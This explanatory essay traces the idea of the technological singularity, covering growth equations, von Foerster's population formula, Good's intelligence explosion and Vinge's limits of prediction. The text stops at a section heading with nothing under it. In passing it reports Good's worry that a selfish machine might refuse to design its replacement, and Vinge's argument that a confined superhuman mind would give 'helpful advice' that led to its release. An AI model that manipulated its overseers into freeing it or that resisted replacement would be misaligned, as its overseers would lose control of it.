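# The Technological Singularity: What the Word Has Meant and Why People Picture It Differently

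## What a singularity is in mathematics and physics, and what technology writers borrowed

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point in the history of technology, which most writers connect with machines that outthink people. Some writers use the term for a moment after which nobody can foresee events, some for a burst in which machines design better machines, and some for a period of very fast but smooth progress, and they seldom say which they mean.

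Two people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether the singularity has come, because they define the word differently. Suppose both accept that AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, that nobody can say what the world will look like in twenty years, and that the economy is growing at about its usual pace. If one of them uses "singularity" to mean the point past which the future can't be predicted, that person will say it is here, while the other, who uses it to mean explosive economic growth, will say it isn't.

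In the summer of 2026, Elon Musk announced the singularity and pointed to AI systems that had broken into outside computers and solved open mathematical problems. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, accepted that the break-ins had happened but attributed them to test environments that nobody had sealed off properly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also said that we are now in the singularity. In *AI singularity explained*, the journalist Harsh Shivam called Altman's remark a claim about a word, not really about a new capability. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term.

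Mathematicians and physicists use the word "singularity" more strictly than technology writers do. Technology writers borrowed two ideas from them, a quantity that becomes infinite and a boundary that nobody can see past, and neither idea implies the other.

### A quantity that becomes infinite

The function 1/x equals 1 at x = 1, 10 at x = 0.1, and 1,000 at x = 0.001. As x approaches zero from above, the function grows without limit, and at zero it has no value because division by zero is undefined. Mathematicians call x = 0 a singularity of the function. They also use the term for milder cases where nothing becomes infinite, such as the sharp corner in the V-shaped graph of a number's distance from zero. The technology writers' first picture of a singularity is the infinite kind.

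A function like 1/x can serve as a forecast if its variable is time. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) uses the function 1/(1 − t), where t is time. It equals 1 at t = 0, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and it passes every finite number before t = 1. The function has a finite-time singularity at t = 1, and this kind of growth is called hyperbolic.

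A finite-time singularity can look unremarkable. One example is a ball that loses the same share of its energy at every bounce, with each bounce lasting half as long as the one before. If the first bounce takes one second, the next takes half a second, the one after that a quarter, and so on, so infinitely many bounces fit into two seconds. The number of bounces per second goes to infinity, but an onlooker just sees the ball come to rest.

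### A boundary nobody can see past

A black hole is a region of space and time from which nothing, not even light, can escape. One forms when matter collapses to within a certain radius, about three kilometres for the mass of the Sun and a little under a centimetre for the mass of the Earth. According to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, no force can then halt the collapse. Lumen Learning's *Black Holes*, an introductory astronomy text, describes the resulting singularity as having infinite density and zero volume.

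Specialists disagree widely over how to define a singularity in spacetime, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009, revised 2025). The most widely accepted criterion is that a spacetime is singular if some path through it ends after a finite length and cannot continue. It is hard even to say where the singularity is, because the geometry that defines location has broken down.

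The event horizon is the surface of no return that surrounds the singularity at a distance. Light that starts inside it never gets out, so nobody outside can learn what happens there. If a distant observer watches a woman fall in, the woman's watch seems to tick ever more slowly, and the observer never sees her cross the horizon. The woman notices nothing unusual. No combination of local measurements could show her where the horizon is, because its position depends on the black hole's whole future, including what falls in later.

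In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares reaching the AI singularity to gliding over an event horizon while everything seems the same as before. If the comparison holds, people could be living past the singularity without knowing it, whereas if the singularity is like 1/(1 − t), some measurable quantity ought to be rising steeply.

Physics gives no reason to expect the infinity and the horizon to always occur together. Conditions at a horizon need not be extreme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a ball of water at ordinary density with the mass of a couple of hundred million suns would sit inside its own horizon. Event horizons also occur without black holes, as a physics text on LibreTexts points out. A rocket that accelerates forever has one behind it, since light from far enough back never catches up. Physicists have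 also studied "naked" singularities, hypothetical ones with no horizon around them.

The same goes for technology. Anyone with the formula for a hyperbola can compute its value for any date before the one at which it becomes infinite. People could also lose the ability to foresee what comes next while every quantity they measure is still modest.

### One growth equation and its curves

Writers who work with the infinite quantity usually start from a differential equation, that is, an equation that relates the size of something to the speed at which it changes:

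dA/dt = cA^p

Here A is whatever is growing, such as machine capability or scientific knowledge, and dA/dt is the speed of its growth. Economists have similar growth models for output. The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent p sets the strength of the feedback, meaning how much a larger A speeds up its own growth. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^p, so the speed doubles when p = 1 and quadruples when p = 2.

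There are three cases:

- With p below 1, A grows more slowly than an exponential. At p = 0 it follows a straight line, and at p = 0.5 it grows with the square of time.
- With p equal to 1, A grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time never changes.
- With p above 1, the percentage rate rises as A rises, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. Heinz von Foerster's well-known formula for world population has this hyperbolic shape.

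To see how much depends on p, we can start with A = 1 and c = 0.02 and measure time in years. Growth then begins at 2% a year for any value of p.

| Year | A with p = 0.5 | A with p = 1 | A with p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 40 | 1.96 | 2.23 | 5 |
| 49 | 2.22 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

With p = 1, A grows by a factor of about 2.7 in 50 years, doubling about every 35 years. With p = 2, the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.02t), which is Walsh's function stretched over a longer time. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, and the next 6.25. Infinitely many doublings take a total of 50 years, just as the ball's bounces took a total of two seconds.

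In the top row, after ten years, the three columns differ by only a few hundredths, and real measurements of machine intelligence are far too rough and noisy to detect such a difference. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, describes this problem in a 2026 paper on the mathematics of intelligence explosions (runaway chains of machines designing better machines). It matters because, near the borderline between two kinds of growth, tiny differences in the feedback determine which kind occurs.

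The date can also be far off even when the exponent is above 1. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, derives the waiting time for a general exponent p. For a quantity that starts at 1, the wait is 1/((p − 1)c) years. With c = 0.02, an exponent of 3 gives 25 years, 1.5 gives 100 and 1.1 gives 500. The wait grows without limit as p falls towards 1.

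Growth faster than exponential does not always reach infinity on some date. It does in this equation because A is raised to a power. Ord and Kendiukhov both give an example that does not, in which the speed of growth is proportional to A times the logarithm of A. The result is a double exponential, a curve whose exponent itself grows exponentially. It eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but stays finite on every date. So a doubling time that keeps shrinking is evidence of growth faster than exponential, but it does not by itself establish that a singularity lies ahead.

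Growth in the real world also runs into limits: a population runs short of food, say, or a product runs out of new buyers. The usual way to model this is to add a braking term that starts out negligible and later dominates:

dA/dt = cA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling. The solution is the logistic curve, or S-curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then flattens out. With the same starting values and a ceiling of 100, the S-curve is at 2.67 in year 50 and the pure exponential is at 2.72, so someone with only the first fifty years of data could easily miss the ceiling. Around year 230, the S-curve is at 50, half its ceiling, and the exponential is at about 100. By year 400, the S-curve is at 97 and the exponential is at nearly 3,000.

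Hyperbolic growth can flatten in the same way. Ord adds that a hyperbola might fit for only a short time and still fit across an enormous range of capability, because so much of the rise comes near the end. That seems right, and it means that a limit to growth is a weaker objection to these models than it first looks, since the objection depends on how high the limit is.

### What an infinity in a model means

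In the worked example, A becomes infinite in year 50. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field believes such a thing will literally happen. He interprets the date as a deadline before which some factor left out of the model must become dominant.

Physicists have long dealt with such infinities. In Newton's theory, the gravitational potential of a particle with no size becomes infinite as the distance to it shrinks to zero, but nobody believes this happens in the real world. Many physicists view the singularities of general relativity the same way, as a sign that the theory is being applied outside the conditions it can describe, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that others consider them real phenomena worth exploring.

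Some growth modellers infer more from the date than Ord does. Kendiukhov quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who wrote in 2001 that such singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". A model's breakdown shows that something it omitted has become important, but the result could be an upheaval or a ball lying still on the floor. Concluding that there will be an upheaval requires a separate argument about what the model omitted.

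An infinity can also come from the choice of measure. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 mathematical description of a black hole contained an infinity at the horizon as well as one at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity at the horizon was an artefact of his coordinates, much as longitude is undefined at the North Pole although the ground there is ordinary. Ord constructs a parallel for AI. Suppose engineers track the average time that a system works before it makes a mistake. When the system becomes perfectly reliable at its task, that average goes to infinity, while the percentage of correct answers just reaches 100. Perfect reliability at one kind of task would be useful, but the system could still be poor at many others.

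Whether growth counts as exponential depends on the measure too. Walsh observes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line for years. Because the rating is a logarithmic measure of a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent, those odds have risen exponentially. A finite-time singularity remains on a logarithmic scale, because when a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm goes to infinity on the same date.

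An exponential curve has no singular point. The function 2^t, for example, has a finite value and a finite slope at every moment. Its graph seems to bend sharply upwards, but changing the scale of the vertical axis moves the bend, and the function grows by the same percentage every year. The lack of a singular point is Walsh's first "quibble" with the subject, because many people who predict a singularity argue only for exponential growth.

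Anyone who expects exponential progress and still names a date must therefore base the date on something other than the shape of the curve, usually a level that the curve passes. Kendiukhov distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. A weak singularity could happen even if growth were linear.

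### Five things the word has named

Writers on technology have used "singularity" in at least five senses:

- It is the point past which prediction fails, because nobody can foresee what happens once minds smarter than ours exist.
- It is an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, each quicker or abler than the last.
- It is the stretch of a smooth exponential curve on which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life.
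- It is an economy that grows without limit, at a rate that itself keeps rising.
- It is a stream of machine-made designs, worked out by theory and simulation, that human science alone would have reached only decades or centuries later.

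## Acceleration and the machine that designs machines, 1795 to 1965

Long before anyone applied the word "singularity" to technology, a few writers argued that history was speeding up. Others, mostly later, thought machines could design better machines. For a long time the two ideas were largely unconnected.

### Condorcet and Adams

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and revolutionary, wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* while hiding from arrest during the Terror. He died in prison in 1794, and the book came out the next year. He argued that knowledge and technology were advancing at a growing pace because science and teaching improve each other. He pointed out that someone leaving school in the 1790s could know more mathematics than Newton had. He also expected the average human life to keep lengthening forever.

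Prasad (2019), in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, credits Condorcet with the first mathematical model of an intelligence explosion. The model uses his jury theorem of 1785. Suppose the members of a group judge independently whether a statement is true, and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty. If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 11 people is right about 75% of the time, and one of 101 people about 98%. Prasad then adds a feedback loop from Condorcet's other ideas. Better collective judgement leads to better schooling, which makes each person more reliable, and to better medicine, which increases the population. Both effects improve collective judgement again.

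The loop resembles later arguments, but "intelligence explosion" seems too strong a name for it. The group's accuracy is a probability, so it levels off as it approaches 1, whereas a hyperbola rises without limit. The theorem also doesn't include time, so it can't show how fast accuracy improves. And the loop involves only people, not machines. Prasad can include Condorcet because he defines the hypothesis loosely, as the idea that accelerating knowledge and technology radically change humanity.

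The American historian Henry Adams tried to quantify the acceleration. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he started from the rate at which coal output doubled and in 1904 proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology as a whole. He later extended the law to human thought. By 1909 he expected the rate of progress to look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

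Coal output is weak evidence for a law about thought. Steady doubling also gives no date at which the curve becomes vertical, because exponential growth is finite at every date.

### What Ulam reported

The word comes from Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation with his friend John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to design the first electronic computers. In a memorial article for the American Mathematical Society, Ulam (1958), a mathematician at Los Alamos, wrote that they had discussed the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. This acceleration, he wrote, "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which our affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

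The remark is one sentence in a long obituary. It contains no thinking machines, no date, no growth formula and no cause for the acceleration. Ulam wrote of the appearance of approaching a singularity, which is weaker than a forecast. He also wrote that human affairs could not continue in their present form, which is different from saying that nobody could predict what would replace them. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who later popularized the word, conceded in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman intellect.

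We can't be sure that the word "singularity" was von Neumann's, because Ulam was paraphrasing him from memory after his death in 1957. In a letter of December 1957, now in the archives of the Institute for Advanced Study, Ulam told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he had written the first draft hurriedly to meet a deadline.

The word "essential" may also matter. In mathematics, an essential singularity is wilder than the one in 1/x. Arbitrarily close to it, a function comes as near as you like to any value, large or small. If Ulam chose the term carefully, he was picturing a point near which anything could happen rather than a curve rising to infinity. He may also have just meant "fundamental".

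### A formula for world population

Two years later, three researchers at the University of Illinois, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), published a forecast titled *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They wrote that the human population would approach infinity on that date "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia".

Biologists usually model a crowded population with an S-curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well. Von Foerster and his co-authors suspected that people are different because they communicate. People can form larger and larger coalitions until the whole species is, in effect, a single player in a game against nature. A bigger population might then be *better* at keeping its members alive. So the authors let the growth rate per person, a, rise with the population N:

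dN/dt = aN, where a = a₀N^(1/k)

Substituting the second expression into the first gives dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k). This is the growth equation dA/dt = cA^p with p = 1 + 1/k, so for any positive k the exponent is above 1 and the growth is hyperbolic. The solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite.

Von Foerster and his co-authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to their own day, and found the values of the three constants that fitted them best. These were K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. The .87 puts the date in mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, as UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), an article for Illinois alumni, points out. Because k is so close to 1, the exponent p is almost exactly 2, and the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number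 of years left until t₀. The growth rate is about one divided by the years left, and each doubling takes about half of the remaining time.

The formula fitted two thousand years of population estimates well, with a typical error of about 7%. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But when run backwards, the formula put a population of one, a hypothetical "Adam", about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe.

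It is hard to say how seriously they meant the formula. UIAA calls it tongue-in-cheek, while TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* introduced von Foerster in 1960 as the latest man to cry extinction, though with "earnest and scholarly equations". The paper is full of jokes. They argued that technology had always kept up with the number of mouths to feed, so our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death". They also made a practical proposal for a "peoplo-stat", some way of holding the population steady by cutting the average family to a little over two children.

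World population did not follow the formula for long:

| Year | World population (billions) | Formula (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.8 |
| 2011 | 7 | 12 |
| 2022 | 8 | 42 |

For three decades the real population was slightly ahead of the formula. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms found it still ahead in 1994, about halfway from the paper to doomsday. But the growth rate had peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, and it has since dropped below 1%, mainly because people had fewer children. By 1980 the formula required growth of 2.1% a year, and the real rate was already lower. So for well over a decade, anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the formula still held, although the feedback it depended on had stopped working.

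I think the most useful lesson of the episode for anyone who fits a hyperbola to technology is to check the growth rate and the mechanism, because the total is the last thing to depart from the curve.

The quoted margin of error, five and a half years, measures how far t₀ could move if the formula is right and only the data are noisy. It leaves out the chance that the formula stops applying, which is what happened. The paper also reassures readers that it extrapolates only 4% beyond its last data point. That is fair when measured in years, but the formula puts infinitely many doublings between 1960 and t₀, far more than the data cover.

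The fit could still be meaningful even though the prediction failed. If we read the date as Ord reads such dates, 2026 was a deadline for some omitted factor to take over. A falling birth rate did so, without causing a catastrophe on any particular day.

Alexander (2019) argues in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* that more people meant more inventors, that more inventions supported more people, and that this loop broke when population growth slowed. He suggests that AI could revive it by turning money into researchers without more births.

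### Good's intelligence explosion

The model by von Foerster and his co-authors did not include machines that design machines, but science fiction had already described them. In John W. Campbell's story "The Last Evolution" (1932), invaders attack the solar system, humanity dies out, and the machines that people built design successors able to win the war. The narrator is a machine, the last of an outdated type. Because Campbell was writing fiction, he could describe a series of machines designing machines without having to argue that each generation would lead to the next.

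I. J. Good, a British statistician and wartime codebreaker, argued in a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), that once a machine is good enough, people can put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" will clearly follow. Machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology. (A 1964 book by Stanisław Lem pursued a similar thought about science.) Good thought the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the situation, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

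In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, but one that matched a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

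The famous version is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Most of the paper is about how brains and machines might represent meaning, and the explosion takes up one paragraph. Its argument goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
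3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

People often leave out the proviso. The collection of Good's sayings at organism.earth, for example, ends the sentence after the claim about the last invention. This makes it sound certain that people would need to invent nothing more, when Good's claim depends on controlling the machine, a problem he does not solve. The proviso is also slightly circular. Good hopes that the machine will explain how to control it, but people could trust the explanation only if the machine were already fairly docile.

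Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his forecast but not his argument, since the argument only concerns what follows once the machine exists.

Step 1 is a definition, and step 2 is a plain fact. Step 3 is nearly as safe but has a small gap. Good compares his machine with any one man, but a large team with good tools would presumably have built it. To improve on itself, the machine has to be a better designer than the whole team.

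The argument depends mostly on the move from step 3 to step 4, where "better" has to mean "better by enough". Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and designs a successor that scores 110. If every later improvement is half the size of the one before, the scores run 115, 117.5, 118.75 and so on, and never reach 120. Each machine designs a better one, as Good says, but there is no explosion. If every improvement is instead a tenth *larger* than the one before, the scores eventually pass any number you name. Either outcome is consistent with Good's premises. The time each design takes also matters, because even growing improvements could arrive slowly if each one were much harder to find than the last.

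Eliezer Yudkowsky, a later writer on the dangers of AI, treats Good's paragraph as a question about how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. The philosopher David Chalmers has since written a formal version of Good's argument.

Good had seen several ways for the chain to stall. In the 1962 essay he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely, and that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise. A selfish machine might also refuse to design its replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. One of the volume's editors added in brackets at the end of the essay that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them.

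## Vinge's singularity as the limit of prediction, 1982 to 1993

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, wanted to know how much anyone could foresee about a world with minds smarter than ours. He came to the question through his own stories rather than Good's work. He said in Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, an interview from about 2007, that he probably didn't find Good's 1965 paper until the 1990s.

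### The story nobody could write

In 1962, in his last year of high school, Vinge planned a story about the first man to have his mind linked directly to a computer. The scientists in the story would try the link on chimpanzees first. In an introduction in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls telling the plot to his younger sister, who found it dull except for the chimpanzee. So he wrote the chimpanzee's story, "Bookworm, Run!", and put off the one with a human hero, which he considered the important one.

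The chimpanzee, Norman, accidentally gains access to every file the United States government holds. He has an enormous memory but the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old, so readers can easily follow him. John W. Campbell, who had written "The Last Evolution" and was by then editing the magazine Analog, bought the story.

Vinge never wrote the sequel about the amplified human. He once tried something similar, and Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge said he had tried a straightforward extrapolation of technology and found himself falling into an abyss. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work about advanced AI, reproduces his account of the letter.

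An author can easily write that a character is brilliant, but to show her brilliant plan, the author must think of it. Ramshackle Vampire (2012), a blog, infers further from Campbell's letter that if we can't understand such a person, we also can't understand a society that such people build.

Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction?* (2025) calls Campbell's position silly, because his magazine had described space travel decades before NASA existed. The comparison is not quite fair, since describing a rocket doesn't require being able to fly. Authors can spend a month on a decision that a character makes in a second, and they know in advance how the plot turns out. These advantages let them write a character who thinks faster than they do, but not one who has ideas they could never have had.

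### From the panel to the novel

Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel at the 1982 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In January 1983 he published a short column in the magazine Omni, which he later listed in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction gives the main passage. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then pass through a change "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He added that the prospect already troubled science-fiction writers, who needed a nuclear war before any story set more than a century ahead, to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

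In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge used a different device. Some characters spend the crucial period inside "bobbles", force fields in which time stops, and come out to find that the rest of humanity has vanished. They argue about the cause. Because they missed the singularity, Vinge could write about it without describing it.

The Omni column puts the singularity at the centre of the black hole, but the event horizon hides the centre from outsiders. Other people soon changed the image. Stewart Brand's introduction to *Technological Singularity*, a version of Vinge's 1993 paper for the magazine Whole Earth Review, mentions a metaphorical "event horizon" beyond which everything becomes unrecognizable. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* credits Vinge with comparing the moment to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole", which confuses the singularity with the event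 horizon.

A black hole's horizon fits Vinge's idea better than its centre does, because his argument doesn't require any quantity to become infinite. The comparison is still imperfect, since Vinge's horizon limits only what people can know in advance. An outside observer never learns what happens inside a black hole, but anyone who lives through a technological singularity will presumably learn something about what came after.

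### The definition of 1993

Vinge gave his fullest account in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993. There he described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The cause he had in mind was specific: people would use technology to create entities with greater than human intelligence. He listed four ways this could happen:

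- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Only the first requires a thinking machine separate from people. Vinge called the approach through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it was probably much easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He claimed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. The projects he proposed included letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. He thought the internet might bring about the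 singularity before anything else.

Vinge's argument for very rapid change started from evolution. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which has to try out each variation in the real world. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds running such simulations much faster would leave us as far behind as we have left the animals. They could also create still more intelligent minds in even less time.

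Vinge thought that without superhuman intelligence there would be no singularity, however fast technology moved, only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In a 2001 interview with Locus magazine, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes, he agreed with von Neumann that the future would become unknowable, but he thought the fundamental reason was that technology creates something smarter than humans.

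Other writers sometimes dropped this condition. In 1989 the novelist Marc Stiegler, crediting Vinge with the idea, described the singularity as a time when technology changes so quickly that the effort to keep up overwhelms us. By that definition, ordinary progress would produce a singularity if it were fast enough.

Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-level mind that runs very fast. At a million times our speed, it would have almost two years to think during each of our minutes. "Strong superhumanity" is a mind of a higher kind. Vinge illustrated the difference with a dog's mind running at enormous speed, which might live through a thousand years without reaching a single human insight. If he was right, the strong kind is much harder to foresee than the weak kind, because we can at least imagine what a capable person would do with more time.

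### The range of dates

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. In the paper's abstract, Vinge gave an earlier deadline, predicting that the technological means to create such intelligence would exist within thirty years, by 2023.

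Vinge's forecast rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, so it depended on how much computing a brain does. Participants at a 1992 workshop he reported on disagreed about this. Some thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons do so much computing that the shortfall might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years, making up the difference would take 15 to 20 years for a factor of a thousand and 50 to 66 years for a factor of ten billion. Counting from 1992, computers would match the brain's computing power between about 2007 and 2012 on the first estimate and between about 2042 and 2058 on the second, though someone would still have to write the software. Vinge's range therefore leaves out part of what the workshop considered possible.

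Vinge gave a longer period, fifty years, in Kelly's *Singular Visionary*, a Wired interview from about 1995. He said the singularity would happen within that time if his ideas were right, and that if they were wrong, fifty years would probably be long enough to show why. About twelve years later, he repeated the range of 2005 to 2030 to Reason magazine but added that the singularity might never happen. He thought the most likely obstacle was nuclear war, followed by the possibility that people would have powerful enough hardware but never work out how to connect the parts.

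Vinge died on 20 March 2024 at the age of 79, according to Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI 'Singularity,' has died*. His range runs to 2030, so it has not yet ended.

### Does prediction fail?

In the 1993 paper, Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place the unknowable millions of years ahead, he wrote, but now their most careful extrapolations led to it in the near future. In the Wired interview he went further, saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

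His own paper doesn't fit that strong claim. He predicted that strongly superhuman minds would communicate far faster than speech allows, and that pieces of a self could be copied and merged. He also argued that people could not safely keep such a mind locked up, because over years of its own time it would think of "helpful advice" that led to its release. These predictions may be poor, but he would have had no grounds for making them if he had believed that nothing could be known. In Locus he said only that the future would be "in some sense unknowable".

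Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for the idea of smart contracts, objects that unpredictability is nothing new. Nobody can predict the stock market a month ahead, and much of the weather is just as hard to forecast. If a singularity is whatever we can't predict past, we have always lived in one. A contributor to Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) generalizes the point. Predicting an event means having a shortcut to its outcome, and a counting argument shows that there are too few shortcuts for most processes to have one.

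Markets and weather are only partly unpredictable, however. An investor can't know next month's prices but does know roughly how much they tend to swing. A forecaster can't say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July but can be confident that July will be warmer than January. Vinge claims that we would lose this kind of general knowledge too.

Szabo's better examples are historical. Few people in the early 1950s foresaw life after the sexual revolution, and few in the 1440s could have pictured a society where most people read. These changes altered the general character of life, but nobody calls them singularities. They seem to show that a future can be unrecognizable without any superhuman mind.

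This is a strong objection to defining the singularity by unpredictability alone. It is weaker against Vinge, who defined the singularity by its cause, the arrival of smarter minds, and treated the failure of prediction as a consequence. He can accept that literacy was unforeseeable and still hold that this arrival would be a different kind of event. But he then has to show that smarter minds would make the future harder to predict than human inventors already do.

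### Knowing who will win

The usual argument that people couldn't predict a smarter mind uses chess. If you could always predict a stronger player's moves, you could make those moves yourself and be just as strong. So you can't always predict them. Yampolskiy (2019), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims to prove a general result, that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans. The word "consistently" matters because even a beginner can predict some of a champion's moves, such as capturing the piece that just took the champion's queen. Arbital adds an exception for very simple, closed domains. In noughts and crosses, people already know the best play, so no machine can surprise them by playing better.

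However, the argument applies to predicting moves, not their results, as Yudkowsky points out in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). Suppose that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, plays an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same move for both in any given position, but he still expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving to the airport in a strange city can't say which way the friend will turn at the next junction. The passenger can still be confident of reaching the airport, knowing that the friend wants to go there and is competent enough to get there.

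One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that a pinball also bounces unpredictably and always ends up in the hole at the bottom, though no intelligence guides it. Another reader replied that anyone who knows the odds of each bounce can work out where the ball will finish, but knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to work out who will win.

An example from Arbital shows why. You play Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, and before each of its moves you write down how likely you think each option is. You then play a program that picks each move at random according to the probabilities you write down. Your expectations about the next move are the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat the random one. If the random program makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably blundered, but if Deep Blue does, it has probably seen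 something you missed, and your prospects get worse.

So the strong claim, that nothing can be known about what smarter minds will bring about, is false. But chess is unusually easy to predict, because we know what the stronger player wants, the rules don't change, and the opponent is weaker. If two players are equally strong, nobody can be confident which will win, and the same would hold for several superhuman minds with conflicting aims. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice who can't foresee a chess program's moves still knows that it won't knock over the board. We might not know all the options open to a mind that can act in the wider world.

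We also might not know what it wants. That would remove the main support for Yudkowsky's prediction, though perhaps not all of it. In an example on Arbital, people find a huge alien machine. They could recognize its superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry electricity without knowing what the electricity was for. Some means are useful for almost any goal, so we might predict that a capable mind will gather energy even if we don't know what it will use the energy for.

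Vinge's claim survives in a narrower form. We may be unable to foresee the methods of smarter minds, but we can foresee some of the outcomes when we know what such a mind is trying to do and have good reason to think it can succeed. For instance, if a superhuman engineer sets out to make a cheaper battery, we can reasonably expect cheaper batteries, within the limits of physics, without being able to guess the chemistry.

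This version has no sharp boundary, because passengers are already in this position with any driver who knows the city better than they do. Campbell's objection in his rejection letter also still largely holds. A forecaster may need to predict only the cheaper battery, but a novelist whose hero invents it on the page has to work out the chemistry.

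## Machines that design future technology in simulation, 1964 to 2008

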